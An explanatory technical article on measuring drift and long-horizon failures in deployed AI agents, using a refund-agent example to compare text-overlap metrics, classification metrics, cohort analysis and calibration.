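# Evaluation metrics for detecting drift and long-horizon failures in deployed AI agents

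## What drift, long-horizon failure and the evaluation cycle mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as searching a database or sending a message, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Companies use agents in customer service, programming and office work, often without anyone reading each result before it takes effect. Operators instead watch scores such as the share of requests resolved, the share of sampled answers that a reviewer accepts, and the number of errors in the logs. An agent can get worse over weeks while these scores hold steady. It can also go wrong over the many steps of a single task without any one step looking wrong.

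### A refund agent and its trace

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for refunds. It reads the customer's request, looks up the order, applies the shop's policy and issues or refuses the refund. The setting comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known answers) in which agents serve simulated customers by means of an order database, a set of tools and a written policy. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the policy for the retail tasks. The agent must establish who the customer is, and before it changes an order it must list the details and get an explicit yes. Add a rule that refunds end 30 days after delivery, and one run, meaning one attempt at one task, might leave this record:

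| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request | The customer wants a refund for a leaking water bottle |
| 2 | Searches for the customer by email | One matching account |
| 3 | Fetches the latest order | Water bottle, $54.04, delivered 12 days ago |
| 4 | Fetches the refund policy | Refunds within 30 days, after the customer confirms |
| 5 | States the item and amount, asks for a yes | The customer agrees |
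| 6 | Calls the refund tool | Refund accepted |
| 7 | Writes a closing message | No further reply |

This kind of record is called a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for recording what agents do, has fields for the tool call, the conversation and the agent's version. It also has separate fields for the model the operator requested and the model that produced the response, which can differ.

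A trace differs from an outcome. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "outcome" only for the state of the outside world after a run. The trace may end with the agent promising a $54.04 refund, but the outcome is whether the payment system has a refund for that amount.

### One run, or many weeks

Drift is a change over time in an agent's inputs, behaviour or results, whether or not the change does harm. Researchers use the word both for changes over the minutes of a single run and for changes over months of deployment.

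Drift within a run usually comes from the conversation history. The model reads that history before each step, so an early mistake or a page of irrelevant text becomes part of the input to every later step. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses "goal drift" for an agent that leaves its assigned goal under this kind of pressure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes how software that compresses a long history to save space can delete a constraint from the start of the task because no later step has used it. For example, after forty messages about a lost parcel, the compressed history of a refund conversation might keep the order number but lose the rule about asking for confirmation.

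*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines drift within a run exactly. A task usually has many correct paths. The refund agent, for example, may read the policy before or after the order. Drift starts at step d if the run matches some correct path at every step before d, and no such path continues to match from d onward. (The paper's formula is looser than this wording, since the first step of any failed run satisfies it.) The steps after d need not all be wrong, because an agent can return to sensible actions for a while and then leave them again. The paper also distinguishes read-only steps from steps that write, which change something outside the agent. If the agent has only read, the operator can delete the message history from step d onward and try again, though a misleading document will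 mislead the agent again if it is still in the mailbox. Deleting the history does not recover a refund that the shop has already paid.

Drift over weeks of service comes from changes in the customers, the shop's rules or the software. It can't come from accumulated history, because each refund run starts with none. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, gives the example of a travel assistant that is instructed to recommend non-stop flights first and does so for months. After its provider quietly updates the model, the assistant occasionally ignores the instruction, without raising an error.

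Authors use "drift" for changes on different timescales. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) applies "model drift" to a provider's silent update, a shift in the requests, and the decline in quality as a single prompt grows long. Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) defines the term as progressive degradation over extended interactions, and counts interactions rather than days. Mixing timescales is partly justified because some agents keep a memory from one run to the next. But operators need different measurements for change over time and failure within a run. If an agent has lost track of its task in one long run out of fifty every week since launch, its weekly scores will be flat despite the fault. An agent whose order tool changed last night may fail at step 3 of every run, even though it has no accumulated history that could explain the failure.

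### Inputs, rules and the agent itself

Statisticians had terms for change over weeks long before AI agents existed. Let X be a request, y the correct outcome for it, and p<sub>t</sub>(X, y) the probability of meeting that pair at time t. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls any change in p<sub>t</sub>(X, y) a concept drift. A change in p(X), the mix of requests, is "virtual" drift, and a change in p(y | X), the correct outcome for a given request, is "real" drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that other authors call virtual drift "data drift" and use "concept drift" only for real drift. Because "concept drift" has both meanings, it is safer to call virtual drift "changed inputs" and real drift "changed rules".

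The agent can change too. Write g<sub>t</sub>(X) for the outcome the agent chooses at time t. Its error rate is then

error<sub>t</sub> = Pr[ g<sub>t</sub>(X) ≠ y ], with (X, y) drawn from p<sub>t</sub>

and this number can move because the inputs moved, because the rules moved, or because g did.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that a model's error can change when its inputs do, even if the correct answer to each request stays the same. This view is more useful to an operator than the one in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), which remarks that there is usually little interest in such input changes because they don't affect the correct answers. Suppose the refund agent is right on 98% of single-item orders and 80% of orders with several items. If orders with several items grow from 10% to 40%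 of the total over the Christmas season, overall accuracy falls from 96.2% to 90.8%, even though the agent and the policy stay the same.

Conversely, an agent's behaviour can stay the same and become wrong because the rules have changed. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the copy of the policy that the agent reads, the agent will still grant a refund requested on day 20, which the new policy doesn't allow.

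An agent can change through its model, prompt or tools. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new model versions, edited prompt templates and updates to the documents an agent searches, all of which can alter behaviour without a visible code change in the surrounding product. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent procedures, observes that a procedure can stop working when the services it calls change, even if nobody has edited it. Most such changes are harmless. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds, including new web addresses and version numbers, and counts a change as drift only if it breaks something the agent's procedure relies on. For example, a new version number from the order tool has no effect, but if the tool starts to return prices in cents, the agent may offer a refund of $5,404 instead of $54.04.

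Changes also happen at different speeds. A tool update takes effect at once, but customers' habits may shift so slowly that any two consecutive weeks look the same.

### Drift is not the same as degradation

Degradation is a decline in how well the agent does its task. It needs a separate term from behaviour change because either can happen without the other. If a shop shortens its refund window and its agent keeps applying the old one, the agent's performance degrades even though its behaviour hasn't changed. It is also common for behaviour to change without degradation, since people update software to improve it.

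*RADE* (2026), a framework for assessing deployed language-model systems, makes this concrete with a simple statistic. Take a fixed set of requests, run the old and the new version on each, and record the share on which the outcome differs:

D = Pr[ g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x) ]

Suppose the refund agent's new version gives a different outcome on 30 requests out of 1,000, so D is 3%. If 25 of those changes correct wrongful refusals by the old version and the other five are new mistakes, accuracy rises by two percentage points. If 15 are corrections and 15 are new mistakes, accuracy doesn't change. D is 3% in both cases, so *RADE* uses a nonzero D to identify requests to inspect. D also misses some real faults because it compares only the type of outcome. If one version approves a refund of $54.04 and the other approves $5,404, D counts them as agreeing.

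The AWS guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* distinguishes data drift, concept drift and "performance drift", and warns that operators who confuse them will fix the wrong thing. The warning is sound, but the list mixes causes with an effect, since performance drift is degradation that changed inputs (data drift) or changed rules (concept drift) may have caused.

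### When every step looks correct

A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it needs. In the refund run, the agent has to find the customer before it can fetch the order, and it needs the order before it can name a refund amount. One problem with long chains of steps like this is that small error rates compound.

Suppose the customer in the table had bought the same bottle twice. One arrived 12 days ago and the other 45 days ago, and the older one leaks. The agent fetches the latest order, which is the wrong one, but every later step is correct for that order: the delivery date is inside the window, the amount matches, and the payment tool accepts the call. The customer sees a bottle and a price, and confirms the refund. The shop has now paid a refund that its policy forbids, and the trace is identical to that of a success.

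Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, calls this pattern a coherence illusion. Each later step adds evidence derived from the early mistake, so the run becomes more consistent with itself, and a reviewer who examines any single step finds nothing wrong. To catch the error in step 3, the reviewer would have to know which bottle leaks, and the trace does not contain that information.

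Tools can start the same kind of chain. Pandey describes services that, when they cannot reach their data, return an old or partial copy in the correct format instead of an error. The refund agent might then read "in transit" for a parcel that arrived last week and refuse the refund. This is a silent failure, meaning the output is plausible and there is no error message.

### The evaluation cycle

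An evaluation cycle is one round of collecting runs, scoring them, summarising the scores and deciding whether to act. Suppose the shop does this every Monday.

The evaluation cycle begins by sampling 200 traces from the previous week's 10,000. What the traces record limits what anyone can find later. If they have no field for language or order size, nobody can examine a cohort, which is a subgroup of requests that share such a property.

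For scoring, Anthropic distinguishes checks written in code, judge models (language models that score another model's work) and human reviewers, and describes a refund task that combines several checks. Code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the amount is at most $100 and that the refund went through, while a judge model assesses whether the agent showed empathy and followed the policy it had looked up. This works well in a test, but the check that the refund went through makes sense only because the task's author already knows that the customer is owed one.

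Next the shop summarizes the 200 scores for a manager, for example as "188 correct, 94%". The percentage would be the same whether the twelve failures were scattered at random or all involved orders with several items.

Finally, someone compares that figure with last week's 95% and decides whether to ignore the difference, read more traces or restore the previous version. By then, a fault that began on Tuesday has been present for at least six days.

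### Why the correct answer is missing

Ground truth is the correct answer or outcome against which an evaluator can score a result. To establish it, Yao and colleagues rewrote each simulated customer's instructions until only one final database state could be correct, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguity. They then score a run mostly by comparing its final database with the correct one. They acknowledge that this check is incomplete, because an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still pass.

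Requests from real customers come with no such answer. To check whether the bottle refund was right, someone at the shop has to find out which order the customer meant and whether the bottle leaks. The evidence may come weeks later, in a returned parcel or a dispute with the bank, or never. It is also biased toward wrongly refused refunds, because a customer who was owed a refund will probably write again, while one who got a refund by mistake probably won't.

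*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from practitioners, collected for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One workshop participant expected that customers would ignore automated surveys, or that only unhappy customers would answer them. The paper also quotes an assessment that correct labels after release are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

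Having the correct answers matters most for detecting changed rules, because an operator can see a new mix of requests by looking at the requests. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* states that if only p(y | X) changes, meaning the same requests now have different correct answers, no method can detect the change without those answers.

### Before release and after

A test before release uses chosen inputs with known answers. The operator can repeat it, and failures don't affect customers. Monitoring after release uses real inputs, mostly without known answers, and the problems it finds have already reached someone. The basic reason to do both, according to Rao and colleagues, is that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and the same model may respond differently to the same input. In its comparison of methods, Anthropic lists "ground truth on how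 agents actually perform" as a benefit of monitoring and the lack of ground truth for grading as a drawback. These are compatible because live traces show what the agent did for real customers but not what it should have done.

*AI Assurance* recommends that operators repeat the old test every day after release, because logs of errors and response times do not show when answers get slightly worse. Whether the repeated test can detect a change depends on the kind of change.

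| What changes | Repeating a fixed test | Watching live traces without ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: more orders with several items | Score stays the same | The new mix is visible, its effect on accuracy is not |
| Rules: refund window falls to 14 days | Score stays the same until someone rewrites the expected answers | Nothing unusual if the agent carries on as before |
| The agent: its provider updates the model | Score moves if the test covers the affected behaviour | A change in behaviour may be visible, but not whether it is an improvement |

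A fixed test can also miss changes to the agent if it runs against imitation tools. The imitation order tool will keep returning dollars after the real one has switched to cents. When the shop shortens its refund window, somebody has to correct the expected answers the same day, or the test will keep marking refunds on day 20 as correct.

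## Metrics that compare an agent's text with a reference

For a fixed test, evaluators can write the expected reply in advance, called the reference, and use a program to measure how close the agent's actual reply comes to it. The four usual metrics for this comparison are exact match, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. Researchers designed or first tested them on reading questions, translations, summaries and image captions, where the text is the whole product, whereas an agent's closing message is only its account of what it did.

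Suppose the refund agent should end a run with "Refund of $40 approved for order 1182".

### Counting shared words

Exact match gives 1 if the reply equals the reference and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer can score 0 if it is worded differently. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test with short answers, ignores punctuation and articles and accepts any of several reference answers. People still scored only 77.0% on it, mostly because one person included a phrase that another left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". In *Quasar* (2017), a similar test, people lost credit for typing "0" where the reference had "zero".

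Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p<sub>n</sub> is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word earns nothing. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a penalty for short replies:

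BLEU = B × (p<sub>1</sub> p<sub>2</sub> p<sub>3</sub> p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>, with B = min(1, e<sup>1 − r/c</sup>)

where c is the length of the reply and r the length of the reference. BLEU normally adds up the matches over a whole test set before it divides, so it scores a system, not a sentence.

ROUGE, which Lin published in 2004 for summaries, originally measured recall: the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the reply. Many papers now report a balance of precision and recall called F1. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), which concerns errors in medical notes, gives the version for single words:

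precision = shared words / words in the reply

recall = shared words / words in the reference

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A variant called ROUGE-L counts the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Here is how five closing messages score, if the shop did approve a $40 refund and lower-case and capital letters count as equal:

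| Closing message | Correct? | Exact match | BLEU | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $40 approved for order 1182 | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $40 refund approved for order 1182 | Yes | 0 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Refund of $400 approved for order 1182 | No | 0 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Refund of $40 denied for order 1182 | No | 0 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| We have sent $40 back to the customer | Yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

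The message with "denied" shares six of its seven words with the reference, so precision and recall are both 6/7. The last message is correct but shares only "$40", so its precision is 1/8, its recall is 1/7, and its F1 is 0.13. ROUGE-1 weights every word equally, so a tenfold error in the amount lowers the score as much as the wrong verdict or a harmless "purchase" in place of "order".

BLEU is erratic on single sentences. It scores the $400 message slightly higher than the correct message in the second row. The "denied" message scores zero only because the wrong word is in the middle and breaks every four-word sequence, so the zero is not evidence that BLEU can detect such errors. Smoothed versions of BLEU remove these zeros.

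### Matching by similarity instead of identity

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed *BERTScore* to address the problem in the last row of the table. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore first uses a language model such as BERT to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The embedding is contextual, meaning that the model computes it from the whole sentence, so "order" gets different numbers in "order 1182" and "in order to". The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when both point the same way. Each reference token r<sub>i</sub> then takes its most similar token in the reply, and each reply token s<sub>j</sub> its most similar token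 in the reference:

recall = (1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> cos(r<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>)

precision = (1/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> cos(r<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>)

BERTScore F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with m tokens in the reference and n in the reply.

This raises the paraphrase's score a great deal, because "sent" and "back" now get partial credit for their similarity to "refund", where ROUGE gave them none. But "denied" also gets partial credit for its similarity to "approved". BERT learns its embeddings by predicting hidden words from their surroundings, and both words fit the gap in "Refund of $40 ___ for order 1182", so their embeddings are likely to be similar. If the similarity is 0.8 and the other six words match perfectly, the false message scores 6.8/7, or 0.97, up from 0.86 under ROUGE-1. If every word in the paraphrase except "$40" has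 a best match with similarity 0.6, the paraphrase's score rises from 0.13 to about 0.65. These similarities are invented, but real ones would also raise both scores, because the formula gives partial credit to contradictions as well as paraphrases, even though only paraphrases should get it.

Context lowers the score slightly. The model computes the embedding of "refund" from a sentence that contains "denied", so the six shared words no longer match perfectly. The size of the drop depends on the model, and averaging over all tokens makes it smaller.

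Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. A word's weight is −log of the share of references that contain it. In a refund test, this can make the word that states the verdict count very little toward recall. If 900 of 1,000 references contain "approved", its weight is 0.105, while a word that occurs in a single reference has a weight of 6.9.

Raw scores also fall in a narrow range because even unrelated sentences get fairly high similarities. The paper therefore proposes a rescaled score, (F − b)/(1 − b), where F is the raw score and b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. If b is 0.80, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.75. The order of the replies stays the same, so rescaling only makes the scores easier to read.

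In their main test, Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of translations. For German into English, its correlation with the ratings of whole systems was 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU. On single sentences the rank correlation was 0.550, against 0.415 for BLEU, so BERTScore ordered two translations as the raters did about 78% of the time and BLEU about 71%. A metric that correlates almost perfectly with human ratings of whole systems can therefore still misjudge individual messages.

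The paper also tests the metrics on pairs of sentences that differ by swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". ROUGE-1 gives such a pair a perfect score. BERTScore reached an AUC of 0.685, compared with 0.536 for ROUGE-L and 0.527 for BLEU. AUC is the probability that a metric scores a random true paraphrase above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The paper calls BERTScore's decline from 0.761 on ordinary question pairs slight, but it lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

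### How well the scores track correctness

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with human judgments of factual correctness. Three people checked 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to questions from Google searches. The paper flagged an answer as false if its ROUGE-L F1 score was below 0.3, a threshold used in earlier papers. This rule caught 96% of the false answers, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were false. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, also caught 96%, and 74% of the answers it flagged were false. (One passage says ROUGE has high precision, but the paper's figures contradict this.) The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages overstate how often ROUGE errs on ordinary answers, but they do show that the judge is usually right when the two disagree.

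Length explains many of the false flags. The same paper found that answers over 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold whether or not they were true. This is unavoidable when the reference is short, because F1 equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. Against the seven-word refund reference, any reply of 40 words or more scores below 0.3, even if it contains the reference word for word. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that longer outputs tend to score better, but that applies to recall, which rises as a reply covers more of the reference and doesn't fall when the reply includes extra words. Operators therefore need to know whether a ROUGE score is F1 or recall before they interpret it.

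One might expect BERTScore to do better on the same questions. *The Illusion of Progress* compared the metrics on three sets of factual questions, this time with the judge model's verdicts as the standard:

| AUC for telling correct from incorrect answers | Llama answers | Mistral answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 |

ROUGE outperforms BERTScore, probably because the correct answer to a factual question is often a name or a date with few acceptable wordings. BERTScore's partial credit for a similar name is then a disadvantage. The judge model's mistakes also affect these numbers, so small gaps between metrics would mean little, but these gaps are large.

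*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) directly tested how metrics respond to factual errors. GPT-4o inserted an inaccuracy into every sentence of a set of reference summaries, changing as few words as possible. ROUGE-L and BERTScore "decreased minimally", while the paper's own fact-checking metric dropped significantly. Minimal edits are the hardest case for overlap metrics, but they were needed because freshly written false text would have scored lower for its wording alone. They are also realistic for a refund agent, which fills the same sentence with a different verdict or amount.

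*REBEAL* (2026) corrupted reference translations in seven ways and counted how often a metric scored the corrupted version above the clean one. BERTScore appeared to handle negation well, almost never scoring the corrupted version higher when the corruption reversed the meaning. But when entities such as names were swapped, it scored the corrupted version higher 95% of the time. The rates for xCOMET and MetricX, two metrics trained to rate translations, were 27% and 23%. The same swap raised scores on chrF, a character-based metric, by 43 points on average. A changed name alone could hardly add that much overlap, so part of the effect probably comes from how the corrupted texts were built.

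The two results are compatible because *REBEAL* tests whether the score falls at all when the rest of the text stays the same, while the summary experiment measures how far it falls. An operator who scores a new reply doesn't have an otherwise identical correct version to compare it with. If a reversed verdict lowers the score by 0.03 and a harmless change of wording lowers it by 0.30, no threshold can separate the false messages from the true ones.

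BERTScore also doesn't reliably detect damage to a text. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) tested this by dropping words from summaries, swapping neighboring words, or replacing words with a language model's guesses. BERTScore gave the intact summary a higher score 60% of the time. ROUGE-1 never did so for swapped words, because it ignores word order and gave both versions the same score.

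*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) applied similar damage to texts in Indian languages and found that negation lowered BERTScore markedly in Tamil and Telugu but much less in the others. A shop that serves customers in several languages therefore can't use the same threshold for every language.

A metric can agree closely with human ratings and still have any of these failures. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a metric should pass separate tests. Its score should correlate with human ratings, fall when a text loses information, and not rise when someone adds empty filler or changes the tone. One test reverses a text's verdict but keeps its structure and vocabulary, as in the "denied" message. Judge models correlated best with human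 ratings of quality, which were available for four of the seven datasets, but these models were still open to manipulation.

Errors in a metric also affect any detector an operator tunes with it. *The Illusion of Progress* examined methods for detecting false answers without a reference, including perplexity, which measures how improbable a model found its own words. On the Mistral answers to the Google questions, perplexity reached an AUC of 0.852 when ROUGE was the standard for correctness, but only 0.584 when the judge model was, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. (The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number, but relative to the starting value the drop is 31%.) When the researchers duplicated sentences in the answers, which changes no facts, the AUC under ROUGE rose to 0.964. An operator who chooses a detector by its agreement with ROUGE may therefore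 get one that detects long answers rather than false ones.

### What a change in the score can reveal

If an operator repeats a fixed test with fixed references and the average ROUGE score changes, the agent's text has changed. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) found that ROUGE and BLEU fell steadily as researchers added off-topic content to summaries, with a correlation of −1.0, while some metrics meant to assess content were less reliable. It also found that BERTScore, like ROUGE, is sensitive to length. A sudden drop could therefore mean that a model update has made the agent wordier, switched its output from a sentence to a list, or caused it to go off topic.

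The size of a drop in the score is not a reliable measure of harm. An agent that reproduces the reference on all 100 test requests has a mean ROUGE-1 of 1.00. If an update makes it write "denied" on five requests that deserve approval, the mean falls to 0.993. If a different update makes it write "We have sent $40 back to the customer" every time, the mean falls to 0.13. The harmless change lowers the score about 120 times as much as the harmful one, so an alarm set for large drops would miss the five wrong refusals.

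Scores can also rise when the agent's answers are no more correct. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the gap between ROUGE and the judge narrowed for most detection methods when the model was first given five sample answers in the expected format. The paper suggests that some of the apparent improvement came from better format matching rather than a better assessment of facts. Similarly, if an operator edits a prompt so that the agent imitates the reference style, scores could rise with no increase in correct refunds.

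Text comparison works best where only one wording is correct. Exact match is the proper test for an order number, an account identifier, a date in a required format or the name of a tool. For the refund message, the shop would do better to extract the verdict, the amount and the order number and compare each one exactly than to average over the whole sentence. The three wrong or reworded messages in the table that include an order number would then be marked correctly. The message "We have sent $40 back to the customer" would still fail because it has no order number, unless the program took that field from the tool call.

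### What the text leaves out

If an agent's reply, "Refund of $40 approved for order 1182", matches the reference, all four metrics give it a perfect score even if the agent never called the refund tool. The score is also perfect if the agent called the tool with order 1128, or if the tool now expects amounts in cents and the customer received only 40 cents. The metrics compare only text, so they can miss a false record in the database. Yao and colleagues avoided this gap in their customer-service benchmark by comparing the final database with the correct one.

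A more basic problem is that live requests arrive without ground truth, so there is no reference to compare against. Even if somebody at the shop wrote one, a single text would not be enough, because reference matching fails when a request has many correct outputs, as Pandey notes. He lists seven failures in live systems in a table and marks ROUGE and BERTScore as detecting none of them.

An operator without a reference can compare new messages with last month's, but the score then measures how much the agent has changed. If last month's agent applied the wrong refund window, new messages that repeat the error in similar words score well. The operator can also compare repeated answers to the same request, but BERTScore among those answers can rise while accuracy falls, because the agent may start giving the same wrong answer each time.

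## Accuracy, precision, recall and AUC

In a refund run, the agent either approves or refuses the refund, and a reviewer can mark that decision right or wrong without comparing any text. Classification metrics count the right and wrong decisions. Each case needs a label that states the decision the shop's policy required.

### Four counts

By convention one of the two classes is "positive", usually the rarer one. Here a request is positive if the policy requires a refusal. Suppose this holds for 100 requests out of 1,000. The confusion matrix is the table that sets the agent's decisions against the labels:

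| | Agent refuses | Agent approves |
|---|---|---|
| Policy requires a refusal (100) | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Policy requires a refund (900) | 45 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

The usual metrics are calculated from these four counts. Precision, recall and F1 use the same formulas as in ROUGE-1, applied to decisions instead of words.

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases = 945/1,000 = 94.5%

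precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 90/135 = 0.67

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 90/100 = 0.90

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 45/900 = 0.05

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.90 / (0.67 + 0.90) = 0.77

A third of the agent's refusals are wrong, even though its accuracy is 94.5%. An agent that approved everything would have 90% accuracy but zero recall. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) warn about this kind of dummy model when one class is rare.

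AUC requires a score as well as a verdict, such as the model's estimate of the probability that the policy requires a refusal. The agent then refuses if the score is at least 0.5. As in the paraphrase test of BERTScore, AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive request has the higher score. Suppose three positive requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and four negative ones score 0.65, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive request scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.65, so AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes.

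### Small cohorts disappear in the average

Suppose an edited prompt cuts the agent's accuracy on Portuguese requests from 90% to 40%. If these are 2% of traffic, overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 50, or one percentage point. With 1,000 labelled cases and accuracy near 90%, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), also about one point. The shop can't distinguish this drop from chance variation, even though most Portuguese requests now get the wrong decision.

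Pandey describes a case like this from a live system, without giving figures. A program that matched clients to records picked a near-duplicate record for one group of ambiguous requests. Aggregate accuracy did not change, and the operators took several days to find the fault through odd spikes in later decisions. He also simulates a failing tool. Accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.84 while the share of incomplete tool replies rises from 4% to 58%, and he argues that such a small drop in accuracy would hardly trigger an alert. The simulation is weaker evidence because its accuracy figures are assumed. For an operator with 10,000 labels, a three-point drop would also be far larger than chance variation.

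Reporting accuracy by cohort makes a fault confined to one cohort easier to see. Among 1,000 labelled cases, about 20 are Portuguese, and the errors among them rise from about two to about twelve. But a team that checks many cohorts will also find some with high error counts by chance. For example, a team might check 50 cohorts of 20 cases each week, with an alarm for any cohort that has five or more errors. A healthy cohort at 90% accuracy reaches that limit in 4% of weeks, so at least one of 50 healthy cohorts sets off a false alarm in 89% of weeks. Raising the limit to eight errors reduces this to 2% of weeks and still catches the Portuguese fault 98% of the time. However, the higher limit misses more of the milder faults. If a cohort's accuracy falls to 80%, the limit of eight catches the fall in 3% of weeks, compared with 37% for the limit of five.

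### AUC ignores the size of the scores

If all seven scores in the AUC example are halved, their order stays the same, so AUC is still 0.92. But the highest score is now 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the agent approves everything and recall drops from 1 to 0. A model update that lowers the agent's scores could cause the same sudden drop.

Hospital risk models can also rank patients well while giving inaccurate scores, which are usually too high. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes kidney injury models built from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on patients up to 2012. AUC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the actual rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The same review also reports results for EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, from 317,292 operations in Britain and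 Ireland. Average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still overestimate their risk. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports an AUC near 0.90 for a thyroid cancer model on patients from elsewhere, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 the model predicted.

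*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* chose AUC because neither the threshold nor the incidence of a disease affects it. That is a sensible way to compare models. For an agent that acts at a fixed threshold it is also a blind spot, and the study adds calibration as a second measure. A model is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example that a prediction of 0.8 should go with an observed event rate of 80%. Calibration error is the average gap:

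calibration error = Σ<sub>v</sub> Pr[score = v] × | share of positives among cases with score v − v |

Suppose the agent gives 100 requests a score of 0.82, of which 82 are positive, and 900 requests a score of 0.02, of which 18 are positive. Its calibration error is zero. If an update halves the scores, the calibration error rises to 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05. Recall falls from 0.82 to 0, and AUC stays the same.

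Calibration error can't replace AUC. An agent that gave every request a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated if 10% of them were positive, but its scores would be useless for deciding which ones to refuse. Measuring calibration also requires labels. The control chart in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), for instance, uses both predictions and outcomes from every time point.

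### Precision moves when the mix of cases moves

Suppose the shop adds a page to its website that turns away customers whose refund window has closed. Positive requests fall from 10% to 2% of the total. The agent stays the same, with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05:

| Per 1,000 requests | 10% positive | 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Right refusals | 90 | 18 |
| Wrong refusals | 45 | 49 |
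| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Precision falls by more than half, mainly because fewer requests need to be refused and the agent therefore makes fewer correct refusals. The number of customers it wrongly refuses hardly changes. An operator who blames the agent for the fall will look for a bug that doesn't exist. Precision can also hide a real fault. If the share of requests that should be refused rises from 10% to 30% while the false-positive rate doubles to 0.10, precision rises to 0.79, even though the agent refuses twice the share of customers who are owed a refund.

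In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern in a chest x-ray classifier. They varied the share of test images that showed fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. Recall and AUC stayed constant, while precision and F1 changed with that share. Recall and AUC stay constant only if the cases within each class remain the same. If the late requests that still get through are the cleverly worded ones, recall will change too.

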